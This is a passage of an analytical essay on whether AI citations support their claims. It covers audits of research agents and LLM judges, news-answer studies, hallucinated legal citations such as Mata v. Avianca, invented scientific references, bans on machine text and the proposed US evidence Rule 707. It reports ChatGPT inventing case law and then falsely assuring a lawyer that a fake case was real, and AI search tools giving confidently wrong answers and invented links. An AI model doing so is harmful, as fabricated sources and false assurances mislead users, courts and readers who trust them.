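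For all 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of linked pages were relevant, but the share of claims that passed the fact check ranged from 39% to 77%. The three open models mostly did worse and produced a usable report with citations for only 17–40% of questions.

In the link test, a link scores 1 if the page loads and 0 if the page is missing, blocked or too slow. A genuine newspaper article behind a paywall therefore counts as a failure. Even so, GPT-5.4 had only one failure in 2,159 tries.

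The relevance check uses a language model to compare the claim with the first 5,000 characters of the page and determine whether they are about the same topic. A page can pass this check without supporting the claim. For example, a timetable page would pass for the claim that the last train leaves at 23:40, even if it listed a different time.

In the fact check, a language model acts as judge, checking the claim's names, numbers, dates and other assertions against the page. The claim scores 1 if the page supports it or is consistent with it, and 0 if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves it uncertain. Onweller and colleagues tuned this judge by reviewing 50–100 of its decisions by hand.

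The name "factual accuracy" is misleading for this result, because a true claim scores 0 if the linked page doesn't mention it, and a false claim scores 1 if the model copied it faithfully from an inaccurate page. GPT-5.4's score of 48% therefore doesn't mean that 52% of what it wrote was false. The score is closest to citation precision, since it excludes passages with no links. It also treats a page that contradicts the claim the same as one that omits it, although a contradiction is much worse for a reader who never opens the link.

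Some of the failures may be scoring errors. The rule for pairing claims with links can match a source to a sentence it wasn't meant to support, and a claim that needs two sources can fail when checked against each one separately. Onweller and colleagues mention using only the beginning of each page for the relevance check, but if the fact check did the same, it would miss support further down. These problems would affect every model, so they can't easily explain why Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38 points higher than GPT-5 Mini.

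Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.4 did worse on the fact check than GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Claude Opus 4.5. A second experiment suggests one possible reason. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as web searches, allowed to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, from 2 to 150. As the limit rose, GPT-5.4's score on the fact check fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude's from 80% to 58%. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout.

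Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model combining many pages is more likely to mix up which page said what. That is plausible, but a model that has searched more may also write more detailed claims, which are harder to support from a single page. The high starting scores may also rest on few citations, since two tool calls return few pages to cite. GPT-5.4's biggest drop, from 79% to 46%, came between 2 and 10 calls, where having few citations matters most.

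A long list of links is a poor sign that a report is well supported, and most users wouldn't discover this themselves. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links at all. The leading models would already satisfy a law that required only working links to relevant pages.

### How reliable the checkers are

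Language models do most of the judging in such audits, and they make mistakes too. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o as a judge on claims written by computer scientists and the papers they cited. Every citation it accepted was correct, but it accepted only 16–17% of the correct citations when it read the papers' abstracts and 36–38% when it read the full text. It sometimes rejected a correct citation because the claim and the paper used slightly different terms.

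A strict judge can make a decent system look bad. Let *s* be the true share of citations that support their claims, *r* the chance that the judge accepts a good citation, and *f* the chance that it accepts a bad one. The audit will report *sr* + (1 − *s*)*f*. Suppose 70 of 100 citations are good, and the judge accepts 80% of good ones and 5% of bad ones. On average, it accepts 56 good citations and 1.5 bad ones, so the audit reports 57.5% instead of 70%.

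The judge in "Cited but Not Verified" must have been less strict than GPT-4o was in Choi and colleagues' test. A judge that accepted 38% of good citations and no bad ones could not give a system more than 38%, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 77%. Its task was also easier, since the wording of a web page that a model has just read is usually closer to the claim than the wording of a scientific paper. Still, 50–100 reviewed decisions are too few to tell whether its *r* was 80% or 95%, and that difference matters when the headline figure is 48%.

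Other evidence supports this. Buchmann and Gurevych cite earlier work in which automatic judges' accuracy fell to about 50% in complex cases, no better than chance on a yes-or-no question. Abu Ahmad and colleagues found that current fact-checking tools agreed only modestly with experts on scientific text. Eswaran and colleagues found that their model judge couldn't match human annotators' exact scores for answers about cryptocurrency, but it reliably identified the most serious failures. It would therefore be reasonable to use such a judge to find answers that a person should review, but not to fine a company because its score fell from 62% to 59%.

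CiteGuard, built by Choi and colleagues, helps models check citations by letting them look up the text around a claim and search inside papers instead of relying on abstracts. When asked to find the missing reference in 130 excerpts from computer science papers, it found the original 68.1% of the time with the best model tested, compared with 69.2% for people. Both figures understate performance, because several papers may support the same claim, and human reviewers accepted many of the alternatives that CiteGuard suggested. Those reviewers agreed with each other 72.7% of the time, so some of the disagreement between machines and people is about citations on which people also disagree.

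### Audits of news answers

News organisations have used human judges to check AI citations. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, describes a test of eight AI search tools by researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, pasted an excerpt from each article into each tool, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. They chose excerpts that returned the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

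The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, according to Fortune (2025). Futurism reports that Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. The tools rarely declined to answer when they couldn't find the article, and paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. Some invented links or cited copies of an article on other sites. Even a licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company didn't guarantee correct citations.

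Few people paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from, so these figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary answers have bad sources. But the tools did worse than search engines at this task, which search engines did easily.

A larger audit that year, the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), used more typical questions. Journalists from the BBC and other members of the union, an alliance of public broadcasters, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The audit involved 22 organisations in 18 countries and covered 14 languages. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major inaccuracies. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly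 because of poor sourcing. The assistants had improved somewhat since a similar BBC test earlier in the year.

Using human judges doesn't remove every doubt. The journalists were judging products that compete with their employers for readers, and the EBU campaigns for rules on AI companies. It is also hard to know what share of ordinary news articles would have a "significant problem" if journalists from other newsrooms inspected them the same way.

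Both audits are now old for this field, and neither seems to have been repeated directly. The EBU was still citing its 45% and 31% figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The closest thing to an update on accuracy is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), in which Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reporting over two weeks in February 2026. The best chatbots got over 90% of multiple-choice questions right about events only hours old, though their accuracy fell by 11–13% when they had to write their own answers. All six did worst in Hindi. These results are impressive, but they don't show whether the sourcing problems in the EBU's audit have gone away.

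Other tests from 2026 had mixed results. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sites. Chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did so better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims circulating online, even after it had published articles correcting them.

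In Canada, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) tested four models on 2,267 news events. The answers linked to Canadian news sites but rarely named the newsroom that had done the reporting. Readers who don't click the links therefore usually won't know whose reporting they are relying on, whereas a newspaper would normally name the source with a phrase like "according to Reuters".

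### How often human authors cite sources wrongly

Medical researchers have been checking each other's citations since the 1980s. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations. They define a quotation as any claim that an author attributes to a source, whether or not it repeats the source's words. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way and that 8.0% are seriously wrong.

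A major error badly misrepresents the source. For example, some authors stated that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, but the sources they cited didn't mention the syndrome. In one minor error, an author wrote "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many of the studies also count it as an error to cite a review article for a finding that the review took from another source.

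The estimated error rate depends partly on the denominator. Authors often cite the same reference several times, so dividing errors by the number of references instead of quotations inflates the rate. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) counted quotations and so got a lower estimate than earlier reviews. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), by the same two researchers who wrote the 2025 review, reported a rate of 25.4%. When they corrected the denominator for those older studies, the rate fell to 17.0%. It hasn't improved in about forty years and is only slightly lower in more prestigious journals.

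If we take the numbers at face value, the best AI model's citations failed to support 23% of its claims, compared with 61% for the worst model from a leading company and about 17% for medical authors. Studies of medical authors vary so much that a new one could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%, and several of the models fall within that range.

The two figures aren't directly comparable. Human raters checked the medical articles, usually two working independently, and they agreed well. A language model checked the AI reports and may have rejected good citations. The medical authors had months to write, and their work was peer reviewed, whereas the AI agents answered difficult research questions without an editor. A fairer comparison would be with an analyst who has an afternoon to write a briefing, but nobody seems to have measured how often analysts' footnotes support their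 claims. Other differences favor the AI reports, because the fact check accepted claims that were merely consistent with the page, while the human figure includes small slips and second-hand citations. Neither figure includes claims that should have had a citation but didn't.

Journals already expect authors to cite sources that support their claims, so a chatbot that did this would be doing what a careful scholar does. A sourcing duty for AI would add enforcement, since editors seldom check citations and human authors' errors mostly go unnoticed.

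There is a fair case for enforcing the rule more strictly against machines, because the check is much easier to build into a machine's work. Baethge and Jergas recommend that editors spot-check quotations, perhaps with the help of AI. A developer can have its system retrieve every linked page before the user sees the answer and remove or flag the claims that fail the check. This fits Evans and colleagues' argument that high standards burden machines less than people, and it puts the work on the developer instead of the traveller. But the check depends on an accurate judge, and one as strict as GPT-4o was in Choi and colleagues' test would reject most of the good citations along with the bad.

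## Invented references and bans on machine text

Checking whether a source exists usually takes a minute, though judging whether it supports a claim can take much more work. Courts worldwide have dealt with more than 2,300 cases involving material that AI made up, mostly citations that nobody had looked up before filing.

### A brief full of cases that didn't exist

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that he had filed it too late. Steven Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, had little access to federal cases through his firm's research service, so he tried ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of super search engine. According to Judge Castel's June 2023 sanctions order, *Mata v. Avianca*, Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline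 for suing. It made the argument without citing any cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT invented them.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found the same pattern in an audit of ten commercial models. In 3,030 responses where nobody had asked for references, the models produced no formal citations, so every invented one came in reply to a request to cite. A duty to cite sources is therefore likely to produce fake ones when a model can't look anything up. Searching helps but doesn't remove the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17–33% of the time.

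Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but didn't look up any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of them. The judge couldn't either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. One of them, *Varghese*, begins as a lawsuit over a man's death and becomes a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* without success. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it answered that it was.

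### What the judges punished

Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He sanctioned the lawyers under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which predates chatbots. Under that rule, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. Because Castel had raised the matter himself, he had to find bad faith, not just sloppy research. He found it because LoDuca had signed without any inquiry and Schwartz had kept quiet about the case he couldn't find. Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and write to every judge named as an author of the fake opinions. He added that the record would have looked quite different if they had owned up when Avianca first questioned the cases.

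LoDuca said in his defense that he had trusted a colleague of more than 25 years, which is ordinarily an excellent reason to believe someone. But he knew that Schwartz had no background in this area of law, and Rule 11 requires the signer to make the inquiry himself. He would also have broken the rule if a junior lawyer had made up the cases. The court therefore held LoDuca, who had vouched for the text by signing it, to the usual standard for court filings rather than a special one for machine text. The usual standard is already far higher than the one for conversation.

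Later judges have mostly done the same. In February 2026, Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Her court, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had earlier drafted a rule requiring lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a human had checked what it wrote. The court received 13 public comments, many calling the rule unnecessary because lawyers already had to file accurate papers, and it dropped the idea. It concluded that existing rules were enough to deter misconduct, though Elrod also wrote in her opinion that the problem is getting worse. A certificate might have reminded some lawyers to check, but they already make the same promise when they sign a filing. One US state did change its rules in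 2026, according to UNC Law Library, to require filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately.

Penalties depend heavily on how lawyers behave once someone notices the false citations. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, describes a case in which lawyers deleted the fake cases from a brief but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly established, which the judge called a cover-up. In another case, a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised. The heaviest sanctions end the case. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge imposed this sanction and then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed his false citations. The payment matches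 the harm well, because the other side normally pays for the search that the filer skipped.

AI has invented facts as well as law. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* concerns police testimony that ChatGPT made up. Jacqueline So (2026) reports in *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* that in November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights banned a lawyer whose submission was full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes.

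### How many cases there are

Most counts come from a database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started in April 2025. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee counts 100 cases, some only suspected (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

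Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. People often misread its total as a count of punished lawyers. Vaquill went through the 1,492 American entries in October 2026 and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. Rule 11 places the same duty to check on people without lawyers, but it is harder for them to meet because they have less training to help them recognise a fake and usually no paid database.

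The number of cases has started to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin credits better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Nobody knows how many filings used AI with no problem noticed, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the database. Some of the decline may also come from errors that are harder to spot. Elrod notes that AI now often attributes false quotations to real cases. To catch these, someone has to read the opinion, not just look up the case name.

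### References to papers that don't exist

Scientists have the same problem, and much better data on it. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections. They searched for each cited title in bibliographic databases and then in Google Scholar. Even before ChatGPT, some titles failed to match because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the excess above that earlier failure rate.

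By August 2025, that excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. It was 0.21% on the biology site bioRxiv, 0.27% in the journal articles of PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Their method can't show whether any particular reference is fake, and it misses fakes that borrow a real title. They infer that AI caused the rise, which is reasonable because the rates are higher in fields and papers whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing.

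These rates are small next to ordinary human error. Medical authors misreport their sources in about 17% of quotations, so a reader is much more likely to find a real paper misreported than an invented one cited. But an invented reference is more revealing, because it shows that the author didn't read the source, whereas a misquotation may only mean that he misread it. Most papers with invented references contain only a few among many real ones, which suggests that their authors accepted a chatbot's list without checking it.

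Review catches few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of nonexistent references get past arXiv's moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. When bioRxiv preprints were later published in journals, 85% of their nonexistent references remained. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented citations that GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found nearly 300 papers with invented references at the main language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

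Automated searches also produce many false alarms. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious references in computing education research and, after checking by hand, confirmed only 30 as invented. The checkers were deliberately cautious, so some of the other 434 may be fake too. Still, a journal that rejected every paper its software flagged would reject many honest ones.

### Who answers for a paper

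In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, said that each author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents "irrespective of how the contents were generated" (FlowingData, 2026). According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence" for a ban, such as a citation to a nonexistent paper or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. An algorithm looks for suspect papers, and readers can file complaints.

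Under this policy, as in Castel's court, responsibility is the same whoever or whatever wrote the text. The penalty is less even-handed, because an author who garbles a title from memory has also published a false reference, but nobody will suspend him for it. That difference is defensible if an invented reference shows that the author who submitted it didn't check anything. The policy is harder on co-authors, since the code, read literally, makes a physicist who contributed one measurement responsible for a bibliography that someone else compiled. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) support the policy but doubt that arXiv can enforce it at scale.

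Several publishers and conferences began with strict rules and later relaxed them. The journal *Science* prohibited AI-generated text in January 2023, then allowed it with disclosure later that year. ICML, a machine-learning conference, banned such text from its 2023 submissions unless it was part of an experiment. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR, another machine-learning conference, instead asked authors to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for the results. Papers that broke these rules risked rejection.

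### Communities that ban the text itself

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, banned answers written by ChatGPT in December 2022, within a week of the chatbot's release. Its moderators said the answers were too often wrong but usually looked right, and took almost no effort to produce. Thousands had arrived within days, and someone who knew the subject had to check each one for mistakes.

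In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors agreed that administrators could delete a page without the usual discussion if it showed clear signs, such as nonexistent references, that a language model had written it and no human had reviewed it. In March 2026, the editors prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite article text, except for light copyediting of an editor's own prose and for translation.

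LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, published a more permissive policy in March 2025. Its moderators allowed AI assistance if the person posting had added substantial work, had verified the information and was willing to vouch for the result. TsviBT's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the same forum, argues for a stricter norm against posting machine text as though a person had written it, because readers want to know what the poster thinks and why. They also want to ask follow-up questions and to have the poster stake some reputation on the answer, so that they can learn whom to believe on which subjects. Two identical texts can therefore deserve different treatment if only one has a thinker behind it. The essay adds that machine text wouldn't be the poster's own testimony even if language models had minds.

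TsviBT also argues against posting such text, whether or not it contains something surprising. If it does and you haven't investigated it, you don't know it well enough to post it. If you have investigated it, you could write something better yourself. If nothing in it is surprising, there is no reason to post it. The first point seems right to me, but the other two are weaker. A programmer who has tested a fix may know that it works and still explain it badly, especially in her third language. An answer that wouldn't surprise an expert may still help a beginner.

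### The cost of checking

All these rules rest on an argument about effort. Writing a plausible answer used to take time, which limited how many bad ones a person could post and gave readers some evidence that he had thought about the question. Suppose an answer takes half an hour to write by hand and ten minutes to check. Someone who writes for an hour leaves other people 20 minutes of checking. If he posts one chatbot answer a minute instead, he leaves them ten hours. If he has to check each one first, he can post only five or six an hour, and he does the work once instead of leaving every reader to repeat it. He also knows what he has and hasn't checked, which nobody else can see.

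This is a good argument for making the poster responsible, and it doesn't depend on machines being less accurate than people. It would apply equally to a person who hired a hundred cheap ghostwriters. The argument is weaker where checking has also become quick. A program can search for a reference's title in seconds, so arXiv could reasonably do more of this checking itself and return doubtful papers to their authors before publication. Working out whether a real case supports a legal argument still takes a reader who understands both.

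The argument also doesn't justify a ban, since a person who has checked a machine's answer has met its standard. Communities go further because they can't see whether anyone did the checking. Courts and journals can worry less about where text comes from because the person who signs it could lose a licence or a career. Many Wikipedia editors use pseudonyms and can open a new account after losing the old one. A community that can do so little to penalize careless posters may find it easier to ban machine text, which takes little effort to post unchecked.

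### Objections to a ban

Critics answer that text should be judged by whether it is true, not by whether a machine wrote it. The communities can reply that origin is evidence when readers can't check every post, much as Hume would judge a witness by the record of similar witnesses. But Stack Overflow justified its ban by the error rate of the first ChatGPT, and the models of 2026 are far better programmers, so that reason has to be tested again with each generation of models. Better models don't weaken TsviBT's reason, because greater accuracy doesn't help a reader who wants to question the person behind a post.

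Bans also remove useful answers, although readers can replace many of them by asking a chatbot themselves, phrasing the question to suit their needs and following it up. TsviBT tells posters to share the prompt instead of the chatbot's answer. This works well on a question-and-answer site but less well in an encyclopaedia, where an article stays missing for every reader who doesn't think to ask. People who write slowly or in a second language lose more than others. Wikipedia's exceptions let them use a chatbot to polish or translate what they have written, but not to produce a first draft.

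The hardest objection to these bans is that moderators can't reliably tell who broke the rule. If machines wrote 100 of 1,000 posts, a detector that catches 80% of machine posts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones would flag 80 machine posts and 45 human ones, so more than a third of the flagged posts would be human. In 2023, Stack Overflow's management told its volunteer moderators to stop most suspensions for suspected AI use, saying that they were suspending too many honest users. Many moderators went on strike, and the two sides agreed that August on what kinds of evidence moderators could use.

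Wikipedia does not treat style alone as grounds for sanctioning an editor, since some people write like chatbots. arXiv's requirement of incontrovertible evidence protects honest writers in a similar way. Both approaches rely on traces such as dead references and leftover instructions, which anyone who reads the text before posting will remove. Moderators can therefore enforce a ban on machine text mainly against people who didn't check it, and those people would also have broken a rule like the one LoDuca broke. A user who carefully corrects a chatbot's draft and posts it under her own name is almost impossible to catch, so the ban affects her only if she chooses to obey it.

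## The proposed US court rule on machine evidence

A lawyer who cites cases invented by a chatbot in a court filing breaks decades-old rules. It is less clear which rule applies when a lawyer gives a jury a machine's conclusion as evidence, such as a facial recognition match between the defendant and a person in a video. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges and lawyers chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, drafts changes to US federal evidence rules and has studied this question since 2023. It published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 and rewrote it in May 2026.

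### How a machine's conclusion can escape Rule 702

Ordinary witnesses mostly tell the jury what they saw or heard. An expert may also give an opinion about events she didn't witness, but under Rule 702 the party calling her must first convince the judge that her testimony more likely than not meets four requirements. Her specialised knowledge must help the jury, her testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, it must come from reliable principles and methods, and she must have applied them reliably to the facts of the case. Lawyers call this the Daubert standard, after the 1993 Supreme Court decision that made judges responsible for keeping unreliable science away from juries.

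Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, uses the example of a program that measures how similar two works of art are. Suppose a painter sues a poster company for copying her work, and the program rates the painting and the poster 91% similar. If an art expert relied on the program, the judge would examine it under Rule 702 along with the rest of the expert's reasoning. But the painter's lawyer could instead call the technician who uploaded the two pictures and printed the result. He offers no opinion of his own and doesn't know how the program works, so Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply.

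The lawyer might not need the technician, because Rule 902(13) lets a party authenticate computer output with a written certificate. The certificate shows that the printout came from the program, but not that the program is reliable. Rule 901(b)(9) does address accuracy, but it requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the result accurate. The rules therefore give parties a reason to leave out the expert, since doing so could let them avoid the stricter test.

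The August 2025 draft applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the rule would have applied to a witness who said the same thing. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

The painter would have trouble meeting all four requirements with the 91% score. Jurors can look at the two pictures themselves, so the score helps them only if it adds something they can't see, such as how often unrelated pictures score that high. The training data may be insufficient if it consisted of photographs, since this case concerns a watercolour. The method needs testing on pairs known to be copies and pairs known not to be. Finally, the technician may have misapplied the method by uploading a badly lit photograph of the painting, or the developer may have built the program to find duplicates in a museum catalogue rather than to detect plagiarism.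 Even if the program meets all four requirements, a juror could easily mistake 91% similarity for a 91% chance that the company copied the painting.

### Cross-examining a machine

The much older hearsay rule deals with speakers who aren't in court to answer questions. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts. Judges generally exclude it, with many exceptions. If a neighbour told the technician that she saw the poster company trace the painting, the technician usually can't repeat this to the jury. The neighbour has to testify herself, so that the company's lawyer can ask how far away she was standing and whether she has a grudge.

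The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output. The remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

This is less obvious with a chatbot, which will answer whatever anyone asks it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) discusses a New York case, *Matter of Weber*, in which a damages expert had checked his calculations with Microsoft's Copilot. He couldn't remember what he had typed or say which sources Copilot had used. The court entered one prompt into Copilot repeatedly and got a different figure each time. It also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and the reply recommended having experts verify them.

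The changes in Copilot's figures were much better evidence about its reliability than its own statements on the subject, which came from the same system that was in doubt. Copilot also has no memory to probe and can't be sent to prison for lying, as a human witness can. But a program can be tested in ways that a witness can't. The poster company could run the program on the painting and 1,000 posters printed before the artist was born, none of which could have been copied from it. If 200 of them also score 91%, that score is poor evidence of copying.

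Such tests are possible only if the company can use the program, and the vendor may not allow it. Under the note accompanying the May 2026 redraft, judges should therefore consider whether the other side and independent evaluators have access, for instance through research licences. They should also consider what records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce the output. These checks seem a better substitute for cross-examination than asking the program questions.

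### The May 2026 redraft

Many commenters on the first draft wanted the rule to require an expert, and the committee considered three versions of this requirement. The first would always require an expert to establish reliability before the judge. The second would normally require one but allow exceptions. The third would also require an expert at trial, where the other side could cross-examine her. Members preferred the second version.

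Under this redraft, the party offering the evidence must still establish the four requirements, which the text now spells out. That party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances", the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate. The party must also give the other side reasonable notice, so that it has a fair chance to respond.

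The redraft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything "machine-generated", a term that most commenters found too broad because it might include faxes and emails. It drops the exemption for simple instruments but excludes facts that judges may accept without proof, such as a distance from Google Maps.

The committee became stricter about missing experts. In November 2025, it tentatively added a warning to the note that the standards would be difficult, and "sometimes impossible", to meet without expert testimony. By May, it had changed this to ordinarily impossible. It made a similar change for systems that nobody can explain. In most such cases, the judge should find that the party offering the evidence hasn't shown the method to be reliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) let the party overcome this by showing how the machine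 learned its task and that it makes few errors. The redraft adds that the account of the training must come through an expert.

Perhaps nobody can give the explanation that the redraft ordinarily requires. The committee's papers quote Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney, who write that even the developers of generative models don't completely understand how the models work. An expert on the art program would probably spend most of her time describing its training and defending its validation studies. This would still have some value, because the poster company's lawyer could ask her who paid for the studies and which pictures they used. She would be vouching for a program whose inner workings she couldn't explain, which is roughly what Sparrow and Flenady recommend for closing the testimony gap.

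A good validation study can still mislead. Suppose that only 5% of unrelated pairs score 91% or more. A score that high looks like strong evidence of copying if the painter saw the poster in a shop and then ran the comparison. But if she found it by comparing her painting with 20,000 posters, about 1,000 unrelated ones would score that high by chance, and the poster shown to the jury could be one of those rather than a real copy. Under the note, judges should ask whether the system was validated in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case. The note doesn't mention this problem, but a judge who takes that question seriously will ask how the painter found the poster.

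### Whether machines face a stricter test than experts

The August 2025 draft applied the same four requirements and the same standard of proof to a machine's conclusion as to a human expert's. Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee as its reporter, defends this partly by citing cases in which judges already apply Rule 702 to experts who rely on software. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a damages expert used one program to score the importance of patents but couldn't explain how it calculated the scores. He understood a second program but gave its factors, including the number of inventors listed on a patent, equal weight without saying why. The judge excluded his testimony. Capra argues that if an expert has to show that her software is reliable, a party shouldn't be able to avoid this requirement by offering the software's output alone.

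Before trial, the redraft asks more of machines than of human experts. An expert can explain her own method, and can even rely mainly on experience if she shows how it leads to her conclusion. A program ordinarily needs a human expert to testify about it, and an excellent record can replace that testimony only in exceptional circumstances.

Once the judge admits the 91% figure, however, the painter's lawyer can present it at trial without calling the expert. The poster company can challenge it with reports, its own expert or inconsistent results from the same program, but has nobody to cross-examine about it. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, from LCJ, an association of corporations and defence lawyers, is mainly concerned with whether the other side can meaningfully test such evidence at trial without an expert to question.

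The committee's third version would have come closest to parity, because someone would have had to answer questions in front of the jury in every case. It would also have made Rule 707 largely redundant by subjecting all such evidence to Rule 702.

The committee's suggested warning for jurors is meant to make up for some of this. It suggests that judges consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong, and that they shouldn't assume it is reliable "simply because it was produced by a machine". An earlier version said that jurors shouldn't assume it was "reliable — or unreliable" for that reason. The earlier wording fits the research on trust better, because people can be too easily persuaded by a chatbot and can also rate a good text lower because of its AI label. The warning isn't especially harsh on machines, since judges already tell jurors not to accept testimony merely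 because it comes from an expert.

Machine evidence would face a much heavier burden than testimony from a non-expert witness. A former colleague who recognises the defendant in a video can generally say so without proving how often she recognises people correctly. If a facial recognition program made the same identification, the party offering it would need an expert, and the court would want to know the program's error rate. This difference can be defended, since jurors can consider how well the colleague knew the defendant but have no ordinary experience of how such programs go wrong.

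### Whether there is a problem to solve

The committee received 59 written comments on the first draft by its deadline in February 2026. Three supported it without reservations, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

The Justice Department was among the opponents. According to the law firm Proskauer, the department's view is that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that the new rule addresses speculative future needs. At the committee's May meeting, the department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said parties weren't yet offering AI evidence without experts. She thought judges could already demand an expert when they needed one, and she worried about common technologies that mix AI with other software. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio (2026), a directory of expert witnesses.

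The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the published text would encourage unreliable evidence instead of keeping it out. The text explains how to admit machine output without an expert, so lawyers would indeed learn that they can try. The redraft reduces that risk by ordinarily requiring an expert, but it leaves the validation route open.

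Others thought the draft had borrowed the wrong test. A submission printed in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) objects to translating "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" to models and algorithms, and calls for the committee to write standards for machines from scratch. This has some appeal because questions about training data don't arise with human experts. But Capra replies that the same program would then face one test when an expert relied on it and another when its output was offered without one. The committee note also meets much of the objection, because its list of questions is about machines even though the four requirements aren't.

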